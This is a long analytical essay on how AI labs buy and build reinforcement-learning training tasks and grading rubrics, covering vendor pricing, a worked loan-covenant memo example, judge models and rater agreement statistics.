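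Mechanize predicted that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task to train their main models. The company sells expensive, hand-built tasks, so it benefits if labs accept this argument, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Barber and Denain later repeated the $2,400 estimate when they discussed task prices, so their article is not independent support for it.

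#### Testing the arithmetic

Erdil and colleagues attribute the group of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but the fuller version of DeepSeek's paper, published the month after their essay, gives 16 attempts per question. *DeepSeekMath*, an earlier DeepSeek paper, gives 64. Still, 64 is not unreasonable for hard tasks. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128 attempts when describing the lowest pass rate they would accept.

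Customers pay $15, but a lab's own cost is much lower. According to 许, SemiAnalysis's podcast guests put Anthropic's margin on such sales at 85% or more. At 85%, $15 of sales costs $2.25 to produce. Erdil and colleagues prefer the selling price because a lab could have sold the same computing to customers. The selling price is the right measure when customers want more than the lab can supply, but the lower figure is closer when the lab has idle computers. Neither figure includes the computing needed to update the model's weights after the attempts.

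The assumption of five uses has since become less certain. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a later Mechanize podcast with Niederman, Yang and Erdil, Erdil said that a typical run uses a single task "maybe a couple of times", because a model that sees too few different tasks doesn't generalise well. The two numbers don't strictly conflict, because the essay's five uses are spread over several runs. But if a lab often replaces its tasks, it won't get five uses out of each one.

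The table shows what happens to the $2,400 when these assumptions change. All rows keep the forecast of 500,000 tokens per attempt.

| Assumptions | Computing per use | Computing over the task's life |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's | $480 | $2,400 |
| 16 attempts instead of 64 | $120 | $600 |
| $2.25 per million tokens instead of $15 | $72 | $360 |
| Two uses instead of five | $480 | $960 |
| All three changes | $18 | $36 |

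Whether a better but more expensive task is worth buying depends heavily on where the computing cost falls in this range. Suppose a lab now pays $200 per task and could buy a better one for $400. If computing costs $2,400 per task, the higher price raises the total from $2,600 to $2,800, or about 8%, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 8% more from it. If computing costs $36, the total rises from $236 to $436, or about 85%, so the model has to learn at least 85% more.

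Even when computing is expensive, the argument holds only if a higher price buys a better task. Some of the extra $200 may go to the vendor's margin, or pay for a second week spent making a loan agreement needlessly confusing. A lab can also avoid some waste by trying each task on its model a few times before training and dropping any that look broken.

#### The forecast a year later

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that the price of good software tasks had passed $5,000, which confirms the prediction for those tasks. The evidence doesn't show that labs pay this much for most of the tasks they train on. Only a few months earlier, Barber and Denain's interviewees were quoting $200 to $2,000.

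Mechanize's staff have also changed the argument. In the podcast, the engineer Stephen Yang said that labs want to buy training tasks cheaply and in very large quantities. They pay more for each task in an evaluation, a set of tasks used to measure a model, because researchers run the same evaluation on hundreds of versions of a model. Erdil agreed, and used the tire comparison again to explain why evaluation tasks are worth the higher price. He added that the computing used on each training task is "kind of small", which is hard to reconcile with the essay. Mechanize had just published an evaluation, so it has an interest in this version of the argument too.

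Erdil and colleagues also expected labs to shift from large numbers of low-paid contractors to full-time experts. Mechanize works this way, and in May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to build tasks and environments full-time, according to Kan and colleagues. But contract work has also grown quickly. Experts logged about 2.5 million hours on Mercor in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full-time, and earned an average of just over $100 an hour.

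### Total spending on data and computing

Vendors' sales roughly indicate what labs spend on this data, because sales figures usually include what vendors pay experts. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, put Mercor's sales at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October.

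Kan and colleagues wrote in July that Surge and Handshake were each selling at a rate of at least $1 billion a year, and that Mechanize, Fleet and AfterQuery were each at around $100 million. Mercor had reached $2 billion a year in June, which brings the total for the six companies to at least $4.3 billion. Some of that revenue pays for simpler work, such as rating chatbot conversations, and some comes from customers other than AI labs.

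SemiAnalysis estimates that labs budgeted much more, well over $10 billion combined, for reinforcement learning data in 2026. Smaller vendors, the labs' own staff and sales growth later in the year could account for part of the gap, and labs may not spend everything they budget. Without a breakdown of the $10 billion, we can't tell how much of it reaches people like the credit analyst.

Computing costs a lab far more than tasks do. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every nine days, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A year earlier, The Information had reported that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following twelve months.

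According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Much of that serves ChatGPT's users, so it is fairer to compare data spending with planned spending on model training, which The Decoder puts at $32 billion for the year. If OpenAI accounts for a third of a combined data budget of $10 billion, it spends about a tenth as much on data as on training.

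Such a lab could pay twice as much for every task and its total costs would rise only modestly. It still has reason to bargain, because it can spend the savings on more tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to manage experts. For the loan task, working without a vendor would save at most $473, minus what OpenAI spent doing the vendor's work itself.

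## Writing a task from real professional work

Most labs keep their training tasks secret, so the fullest accounts of how to write one come from tests. Two especially detailed accounts are *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, and *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from Mercor. Neither is a training set, but their methods are still a good guide, because writing a test task and writing a training task both start with a realistic request, the files that go with it, and a finished piece of work. The products overlap too, since a job advertisement from OpenAI describes training models to make documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, which many GDPval tasks also require.

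### From a quarterly chore to a graded task

The published methods come to roughly six steps:

1. Choose an occupation and a piece of work that recurs in it.
2. Collect the request that started the work and the files it needed.
3. Write the instruction as a manager would.
4. Do the work and record how long it takes.
5. Have a current model attempt it several times.
6. Revise the task until the model fails because the work is hard, and not because the wording is unclear.

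The credit analyst can do the first two steps quickly. Banks regularly check whether borrowers have kept to their limits, so a model that learns to do this will use the skill often. She needs the loan agreement, the company's accounts and the email in which her manager asked for the memo.

The third step is difficult because experts who know that a machine will read the instruction are tempted to explain too much. Handshake AI tried to prevent this on Project Stagecraft, which it runs for OpenAI. A contractor estimated that the project had 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming*, an excerpt from a Business Insider story. Under the guidelines, freelancers had to invent a persona from their own industry and write as if asking a colleague to do real work. They had to give the context, the goal,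 the reference material and the desired product, but not adjust the level of detail based on what they guessed "AI will need", DigitalToday reports. In one example, a specialist nurse asks for a ten-page review of the medical literature on a disease.

For the loan memo, the instruction might be: "Please draft the June memo on whether the company kept to the debt limit in its loan agreement. Everything is in the folder." The analyst doesn't tell the model to check how the agreement defines earnings, because she wants to see whether it will do so without being told.

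She then writes the memo herself before looking at the model's attempts, because a fluent wrong answer could influence hers. In a small study that Mercor advertised as *Business Domain Expert*, each of 25 experts was likewise to solve one task before ranking five model attempts at it.

Recording the time is worthwhile because experts estimate it badly. Vidgen's team had people who had not seen 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks do them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, while the estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours, about 24% too high. (Vidgen and colleagues give the error as 33%, but they reach it by comparing the real time for the 96 tasks with the estimate for all 480.)

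#### The first draft is too easy

Suppose the analyst's first draft uses a borrower whose agreement allows management to add back every one-off cost. The right ratio is $420 million divided by $110 million, or 3.82, and the borrower is within its limit. The model gets this right in all sixteen attempts, so it learns nothing from the task. The analyst also can't tell whether the model opened the agreement, because management's figure happens to be correct.

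She remembers another borrower whose agreement capped add-backs at $5 million, and she adds that clause to the task. The clause is one sentence in a very long document, but it changes the correct ratio to 4.2 and reverses the conclusion. Now a model that skips the definition gets the wrong answer.

Her second draft is ambiguous. She asks the model to "calculate the company's leverage", but the company holds $30 million in cash, which many analysts would subtract from debt. If the model finds the cap and then subtracts the cash, it divides 390 by 100, gets 3.9 and reports that the company kept to its limit. The grader's answer is 4.2, so the attempt is marked wrong, although a competent colleague might have read the request the same way.

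So she goes back to asking about the limit in the loan agreement. The agreement counts all debt without subtracting cash, so there is only one right answer. The instruction still doesn't mention add-backs. This time four of the sixteen attempts find the cap, and the other twelve fail the way she wanted, by accepting management's earnings without question.

A useful rule for the sixth step is to add whatever a colleague would need in order to know what the manager wants, and to leave out how to do the work.

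#### How hard to make it

If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that he avoided such tasks unless another expert had solved them without seeing the answer. But another person they interviewed wanted some tasks with a success rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because tasks that a model can't do at first become learnable later in training. A lab might drop a task for harder ones once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The model writes a complete loan memo in three of sixteen attempts, or 19%, which is above zero and well below 70%.

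An author can always lower the pass rate by making a task awkward, for example by hiding the agreement among forty badly scanned pages. Mercor, in its advice on building test sets, warns against contrived prompts that make a model fail but don't reflect real situations. Its own example of a strong prompt is only partly realistic, though. An investor is looking for companies to buy in Malaysia and wants to know how many have an average profit margin of at least 15%. The prompt also states how many decimal places to keep at each stage, whether to round before or after the next calculation, and how to average companies with a missing year. Few managers include such rules in a request. Presumably the author added them so that every correct attempt would produce the same number, which makes grading much easier.

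The choice of model in the fifth step also affects which tasks survive. The experts who wrote tasks for APEX-Agents could try their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. When Vidgen's team tested eight models in January 2026, each of those three passed about 18% of tasks at a single try. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the experts had not used, passed 24% and 23%. The other three models, which were weaker and also had not been used, did worse than all of these. GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 and may have been better. But Gemini 3 Flash is the lighter version of Gemini 3 Pro, so its lead suggests that the experts had partly selected for the particular mistakes of the models they tried. That makes a test slightly unfair to those models. A lab that commissions training tasks for its own model wants this kind of selection, though the tasks may then be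 worth less to a second buyer.

### Adapting one's own past work

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval by asking professionals to turn work they had done into tasks. To choose the occupations, they took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then picked the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. To identify the computer-based occupations, they took each occupation's list of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not. An occupation counted as computer work if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it.

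The tasks cover 44 occupations, with at least 30 tasks for each and 1,320 in all. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of those who applied. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the professional's finished product. Human reviewers checked each task at least three times, and five times on average.

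Patwardhan's team gives the average length of a GDPval task as seven hours, but a table covering the full set puts the mean at 8.6 hours and the median at 4. A few very long tasks raise the mean, including one of 605 hours that alone adds almost half an hour. At ordinary US wages, the work in the median task is worth $147. Training tasks usually sell for $200 or more, so a lab may well pay more for a task than an employer would pay for the work it imitates.

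Past work contains many details that nobody would think to invent, such as an add-back that management describes differently in two places, but the author has to disguise the client. In the loan case, she could change the company's name and multiply every amount by 0.7. Debt becomes $294 million, earnings under the agreement become $70 million and the cap becomes $3.5 million. The ratio stays at 4.2 and management's version stays at 3.82, but none of the real amounts remain.

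A professional who writes a task from her own work may know the case too well to notice what the files leave out. For example, a bank may have decided by phone two years ago how to treat a disputed cost, and she may forget that the files don't record the decision. One of GDPval's reviewers therefore had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could do the task with the context provided.

### Uploading the original files

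Disguising a case takes time and can remove the details that made it realistic. A lab can ask for the original files instead. On 9 January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from their current and former jobs. Each submission had the same two parts as a GDPval task, the original request and what the contractor produced in response. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*, contractors were to send the actual Word documents, PDFs, slide decks, spreadsheets, images or code, not summaries. OpenAI stressed that it wanted tasks they had "actually done", though it also accepted realistic invented ones.

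According to an internal document, OpenAI was collecting the work "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks". News reports, including Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, say the files were also for training. The files' format would allow both uses.

OpenAI told contractors to remove or anonymise personal information, proprietary or confidential data, and "material nonpublic information", such as internal strategy or details of unreleased products. It pointed them to Superstar Scrubbing, a ChatGPT-based tool, for help.

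The loan memo shows how difficult this would be. The analyst can easily delete the names of the company and its lenders. But if the company hasn't announced that it broke its limit, the memo's conclusion is material nonpublic information, and the memo is useless without it. The exact amounts and an unusual clause could also identify the deal to anyone who worked on it. And if she pastes the memo into a ChatGPT-based tool to clean it, she may be disclosing the unredacted version to an outside company.

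Experts including Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, warned WIRED that a lab could face claims of trade secret misappropriation if it leaves contractors to decide what is confidential. Contractors could also break nondisclosure agreements with former employers, even after scrubbing their work samples (Hills, 2026, *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples to Benchmark AI*). OpenAI declined to comment. It isn't publicly known whether its contracts move some of this liability to the contractors or to Handshake.

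The former employer has the most to lose when a contractor uploads its files, but nobody asks its permission. This is a practical problem for labs as well as a legal one. The contractors who are most careful about confidentiality will upload the least, so a lab could get its most realistic files from the people it should trust least to remove secrets. Labs can avoid this by asking the firm itself for real files, as Anthropic does when it approaches financial institutions one by one.

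### Simulating a whole firm

Mercor avoided the problem in APEX-Agents by having experts create the files. Its staff call each set of files a world. A world begins with a project, such as a consulting firm's five-year expansion plan for a wellness company. A team of experts takes roles such as partner, associate or analyst, and one of them plays the customer. Over five to ten days, they plan, do research, email one another, and produce the spreadsheets, reports and slides that the customer asked for. After the project is finished, experts write tasks that use the files it produced.

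For the loan memo, one expert might play the borrower's finance director and send accounts with the full $15 million added back, along with a cheerful email about the quarter. Another might play the head of credit. By the end of the week, the folder would hold the agreement, an outdated draft of it, several spreadsheets and a lot of irrelevant chat, so the model would have to find the right document as well as read it.

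Mercor built 33 worlds in this way: 10 in investment banking, 11 in management consulting and 12 in corporate law. Of these, 22 contain only fictional organisations, 9 put real companies into fictional situations and 2 mix the two. A model can use email, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets and other office software, but not web search.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 44 | 3 |
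| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 480, all public |
| Authors' average experience | 14 years | 12.9 years |
| Expert's time per task | 8.6 hours on average, median 4 | 1.8 hours on average, as estimated |
| Files supplied | About 2 per task | About 166 per world |
| What the model hands in | Usually a finished file | A message in 422 tasks, a file in 58 |

APEX-Agents tasks therefore have a much richer setting but usually require a smaller output. In a short example that Vidgen's team published, the model has to calculate one company's price-earnings ratio and is told the two places where the inputs are. The professionals who built that world had produced finished reports and models for their client. A single figure is far easier to grade than a report, and some figures take many steps to reach, but a model trained mostly on such tasks would get little practice at writing reports.

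A simulated firm is also expensive. Vidgen's team doesn't give the size of the project teams or their pay, but four people working eight hours a day for seven days at $90 an hour would cost about $20,000. A world supports 14.5 tasks on average, so building it would cost nearly $1,400 per task before anyone has written one, which is about the full price of the loan task in the earlier example. Writing 50 tasks from the same world would cut this to about $400 per task, although a model trained on all 50 might begin to learn the details of that particular firm.

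Mercor's experts can write emails and accounts, but they can't easily build the software a firm runs on. In July 2026 Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, a start-up that makes working imitations of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack. The companies did not disclose the price (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Mercor's chief executive says Deeptune has recreated hundreds of business applications (Foody, 2026, *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*). He had invested in Deeptune himself, which is a reason to treat his claim with some caution.

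The purchase still makes sense for tasks like the loan memo. A real analyst who finds a breach writes the memo and also records the breach in the bank's loan system, which may set off a review. With a copy of that system, the grader could check whether the model had changed the right record. Developers also train models in simulated companies, including Surge AI's CoreCraft.

### Which work gets covered

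These methods all require someone to choose an occupation, and the choices so far have been lopsided. For *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026), Mercor used a language model to match the tasks in 29 tests, including its own, to the 923 US occupations in O*NET. Mercor counted a work task as covered if at least five test questions matched it. By that measure, 208 occupations have at least one covered task, and the tests cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%.

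| Type of work | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Law | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The tests are more likely to cover an occupation if its total pay is higher. They cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though language models could plausibly do much of it. GDPval's selection method would produce this pattern, since it starts from the occupations that earn the most in total. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, because an expert takes about as long to write a task for court clerks as for lawyers, and far fewer customers would pay for the result.

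Mercor, which sells training tasks, also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that tests cover little or not at all. Sellers couldn't fill all of that gap, because the 923 occupations make up the whole labour force, including bricklayers and waiters, whose physical work a model can't learn from documents. Mercor calls the results provisional. It left out tests that the best models had already mastered, limited the number per field, and used a language model to estimate working hours. The results also cover only tests, not what labs train on. Labs may have trained on the work of court clerks without telling anyone, and Project Stagecraft already covers farming, music composition and commercial flying.

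Counting by occupation can also mislead, because a lot of office work isn't specific to any occupation. OpenAI classified a sample of work-related ChatGPT messages from American users and found that 61.5% concerned generic tasks such as writing emails or scheduling meetings, while only 21.8% concerned tasks historically associated with the user's own occupation. Messages show what people already ask a chatbot to do, which may be quite different from how they spend their time or what their employers would pay for. Still, a lab that commissions a separate set of tasks from each of 44 professions could end up with many tasks that cover the same generic work, such as writing emails.

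### What gets lost when a job becomes a task

Tasks leave out much of the working day, even in the best-covered occupations. Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers from its network, who said that core professional activities took up 47% of their time. Meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time took up the rest. Mercor used the survey's breakdown of core activities to plan the APEX-Agents tasks.

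Tasks also tend to begin after someone has worked out what needs doing. Patwardhan's team tested how much this matters by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experts who graded GDPval's tasks had rated 89% of the original instructions about as clear as those they would get at work. So either real managers give fuller instructions than people often assume, or professionals don't notice how much they fill in for themselves.

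*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to work after it is handed in. In one GDPval task, the model plays a federal grants manager and builds a tool for assessing each applicant's risk. Graders compare the tool with an expert's, but nobody uses it to review a grant, approves it, files it or audits a decision that depended on it. A high score therefore shows that the model can produce a specified document, but is much weaker evidence that it can manage grants. One co-author works at Raycaster AI, a company whose interest in the question isn't stated, but readers can check the argument against the published task.

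Hua and colleagues suggest asking whether a piece of work uses the right materials, stays within the role assigned, and leaves the next person what they need. The credit analyst can build some of this into her task. She can put a superseded agreement in the folder beside the current one, so that the model has to use the dates to pick the right one. She can ask for a memo that the credit committee could check without opening the agreement. She can say that only the head of credit may tell the borrower about a breach, then see whether the model drafts an email to the borrower anyway.

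Conversation is harder to include. In practice, she would probably phone the finance director and ask why $15 million of costs should count as one-off. An expert plays the customer while Mercor builds a world, but the model that later attempts the task gets a single instruction and has nobody to question. Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments where the model and a user exchange several messages. For the loan memo, someone would have to write down what the finance director knows, what he would rather not say, and which questions would get him to reveal it.

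## Writing the rubric or test that grades the work

Once the analyst has chosen the brief and the files, she has to decide how to score memos that the model hasn't written yet. A program is the most predictable grader because it gives the same memo the same score every time, and it costs almost nothing to run. But it suits only a narrow range of work. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists competition mathematics, programming problems that come with tests, questions with a multiple-choice or very short answer, and exact instructions about form, such as using a word five times.

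A program can also run its check correctly and still pass bad work. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, has 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a paper from the vendor Surge AI, point out that a model can write nonsense and still pass, as long as it leaves out commas and the letter "c". A program that searches the loan memo for "4.2" would likewise accept a wrong answer such as "The ratio is 3.82, well below the 4.2 that some people feared."

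A comparison with a known answer avoids this if the model must put its answer in an agreed place, such as one cell of a spreadsheet. The correct answer must also be hard to reach by mistake or by luck. If the analyst asked only whether the company broke its limit, a model that ignored add-backs would divide 420 by 95, get 4.42 and correctly answer yes. A guess would be right half the time. The correct ratio, 4.2, is much harder to reach by luck, although checking it doesn't test whether the memo explains anything.

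Grading the explanation takes a rubric and a judge model. The judge is most trustworthy when the memo and the criterion together contain all the information needed for grading, and when someone has compared its verdicts with an expert's. It makes sense to keep the program for whatever a program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), twelve models judged answers to IFEval's instructions and were right on 81% to 91% of criteria that a program gets right every time.

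### Rules for writing criteria

The usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing. Mehta and colleagues think rubric writers can take this too far, and ask that each criterion test the smallest meaningful unit instead. For example, the analyst could split "gives a ratio of 4.2" into four criteria: the memo states a ratio, names the limit, compares the two, and gives 4.2. A memo that compares an incorrect ratio of 3.82 with the limit would then earn three of the four points.

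Criteria that are too broad cause trouble as well. If one criterion asks for the right ratio, a citation and a clear layout, the judge has to decide how to score a memo that has only two of the three. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) told the experts who worked on *PRBench*, a set of law and finance tasks from Scale AI, not to bundle requirements. Yet one criterion in a rubric they published gives ten points for naming all four steps that should follow an early warning of a cash shortage, presumably because its author thought a plan with only three would fail. Labs pay experts partly for the professional judgment needed to decide which facts belong together.

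The criteria should also follow what the user wants, even where the literal wording suggests something else. In an example from Surge, a user who fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A literal rubric would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and a model trained on many such rubrics would learn to ignore context. Before writing any criteria, Surge's rubric writers read several model answers and restate the request in their own words, including the reason for it. The credit analyst might write, "The committee has to decide what to do about this loan, and needs to trust the ratio without redoing it." That restatement justifies a criterion for showing the calculation, a requirement that isn't in the brief.

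Factual criteria should contain the answer. A judge model can check a response directly against "gives earnings of $100 million, after capping add-backs at $5 million", but with "uses the correct definition of earnings" it has to supply the definition itself, possibly by guessing. The judge may have very little else to work from. In ProfBench it gets the response and one criterion but not the original request, which Wang and colleagues left out partly because it might confuse the judge.

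Surge then tests each criterion on the judge model:

1. The author drafts the criterion and marks a sample answer by hand.
2. The judge marks the same answer. If the two disagree, the author looks for an ambiguity in the wording and rewrites it.
3. The author edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too.

One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. The author then specified poetic alliteration, meaning repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, and the judge graded both versions correctly.

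The analyst might test the loan memo criterion "concludes that the borrower has broken the limit" by taking a memo with the correct ratio of 4.2 and changing only the last sentence to say the borrower is within its limit. If the judge still passes the memo, the judge is probably inferring the breach from the ratio. She could fix this by requiring the memo to state the breach in words.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test for criteria that the rubric's author forgot to write, which flipping verdicts can't reveal. Using the medical conversations in HealthBench, the researchers insert an error into an answer and grade both versions. If no verdict changes, the rubric has missed the error. The analyst could try this by adding an invented sentence to a perfect memo, saying that the bank has already waived the breach. The memo could still meet every criterion and badly mislead the committee.

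A good rubric can also become too easy. Once every memo gives 4.2 and cites the clause, they all get the same score and the model stops learning. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that misranking the best answers does the most damage. In the paper's calculations, a grader that ranks the top answers backwards ruins the result as training continues, while one that ranks only the top tenth correctly does almost as well as a perfect one.

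Their remedy is to take the two best answers, work out what makes one better, and add that difference to the rubric. A language model did this in their experiments. On finance questions, the model trained with the first-draft rubrics gave better answers than a comparison model 37.2% of the time. This rose to 49.6% with rubrics revised over four rounds of comparing strong and varied answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. A person could use the method too. An analyst comparing two good loan memos might notice that only one says the company must repay $20 million to get back to its limit.

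### From verdicts to a score

Surge sorts criteria into required, bonus and penalty groups, and combines the judge's verdicts as

$$r = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{req}}} s_c \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{bonus}}} s_c \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{pen}}} (1-s_c)$$

Here *s* is 1 if the memo satisfies a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A memo satisfies a penalty criterion by avoiding the error, so 1 − *s* is 1 only when the memo makes the error. Each group's total is divided by the number of criteria in the group, and an empty group counts as zero. The weights α and β set how much bonuses and penalties count.

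Suppose the analyst requires the loan memo to include five things: earnings of $100 million, a ratio of 4.2, the conclusion that the borrower has broken the limit, a citation of the clause that defines earnings, and the calculation. She adds one penalty, for telling the lender that the borrower complies, and sets β to 0.5. She uses no bonus, although the $20 million repayment would make a good one.

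A memo might cite the clause but not apply its cap, show 420 divided by 110, and confidently but wrongly report no problem. It meets two of the five required criteria, so it scores 2/5 = 0.4 without the penalty and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 with it. A correct memo that leaves out its calculation meets four criteria and makes no penalised error, so it scores 0.8 either way.

The analyst's original rubric gave credit for citing the clause only if the memo also applied the cap, so the wrong memo would have earned nothing. Scoring the two separately gave that memo credit it didn't deserve, which the penalty removes.

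PRBench instead has the expert assign each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero. The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of the response, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The last column below uses invented weights for the loan memo: 10 for the conclusion, 8 each for the earnings and the ratio, 5 for the clause, 4 for the calculation and −10 for the false assurance.

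| Memo | Required criteria only | With the penalty | PRBench's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, but omits the calculation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Cites the clause, but admits it can't work out the ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.03 |

The penalty ranks an honest, unfinished memo above a false one, but it changes little when none of the attempts is honest about being unfinished. Suppose sixteen attempts consist of twelve confident wrong memos, three complete ones and one without its calculation. Under GRPO, the multiplier for each wrong memo is −0.57 with or without the penalty. If some of the twelve had been honest and unfinished instead, the penalty would make GRPO discourage the false memos most strongly, rather than the honest ones.

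Akyürek and colleagues tell rubric authors not to penalize one mistake twice. This penalty comes close to doing that, because a memo with the wrong conclusion also loses the point for its conclusion. The overlap is defensible here, since a memo with no conclusion loses the point but does not incur the penalty.

There isn't much evidence yet on how useful penalties are. Mehta and colleagues set both α and β to zero when they trained a model to follow instructions, so the 0.5 here is only an illustration. Gunjal and colleagues removed all criteria about pitfalls from their medical rubrics, and the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. A language model had written those criteria, and the researchers suspect it was poor at anticipating serious errors. The credit analyst can write more specific criteria because she has seen people trust management's earnings before.

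### Adding up criteria or asking for one mark

Gunjal and colleagues also compared two ways of using a rubric. In one, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion and a program adds up the results, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

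The single mark worked best overall. Fixed weights were easier to control but brittle and hard to tune. In a separate test, removing the importance labels did no harm, with a score of 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

A single mark works much less well when the judge has no rubric. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained on marks given without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric written from that answer. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. Still, judges clearly benefit from knowing what to look for, and weaker judges benefited most. One generic list of criteria did worse than a separate rubric for each question.

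If the judge gives a loan memo a single mark of 6 out of 10, the analyst who wrote the rubric can't tell whether the judge missed the clause or marked the memo down for its prose. Separate verdicts on each criterion show her which one to rewrite, and Surge's method of flipping verdicts depends on them.

Judging each criterion separately also costs more. Rezaei and colleagues calculate that training on 12,519 medical questions, with 16 attempts at each and five passes through the set, takes about a million calls to the judge when each call covers a whole rubric. With 19 criteria per rubric, the median in Surge's set, judging them one at a time would take 19 million calls. At the prices in ProfBench, those calls would cost roughly $4,000 with a version of GPT-OSS-120B, a freely available OpenAI model, and more than $200,000 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two judges were equally good overall,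 so a cheaper judge is worth testing.

### Three large sets of expert rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the largest. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, about ten per conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part. Of these, 186 made 60,896 judgments about whether answers met 34 criteria that recur across conversations, to see how consistently people apply such criteria.

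PRBench has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 grading criteria written by 182 professionals. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. Each wrote questions that they or their clients might ask, then a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each question. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules for writing them. Finally, an independent expert judged whether each criterion was justified, and approved 93.9% of them.

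ProfBench, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is much smaller but required more work from each author. Its 38 experts wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, spending 10 to 20 hours on each. For each task, one expert wrote the request and 15 to 60 criteria, gave a reason for each criterion, and then marked three models' answers against all of them. Wang and colleagues banned the use of language models throughout and limited each expert to five tasks. Even so, reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement. Reasoning accounts for 63% of the criteria, finding the right information for 34% and style for only 3%.

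Surge built a training set of 1,000 requests, each with 10 to 40 criteria. For each request, one expert wrote the request and a sample answer, and the criteria were based on that answer. A second expert reviewed the result, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Models can write rubrics far more cheaply, but reviewers returned two-fifths of the criteria even when careful professionals wrote them.

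### How often judge models agree with experts

Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench, so they were unanimous on 77.5%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who each said "met" at random that often would agree in about 65% of cases. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

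where *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If every case had exactly two graders, as most did, HealthBench's kappa would be about 0.36.

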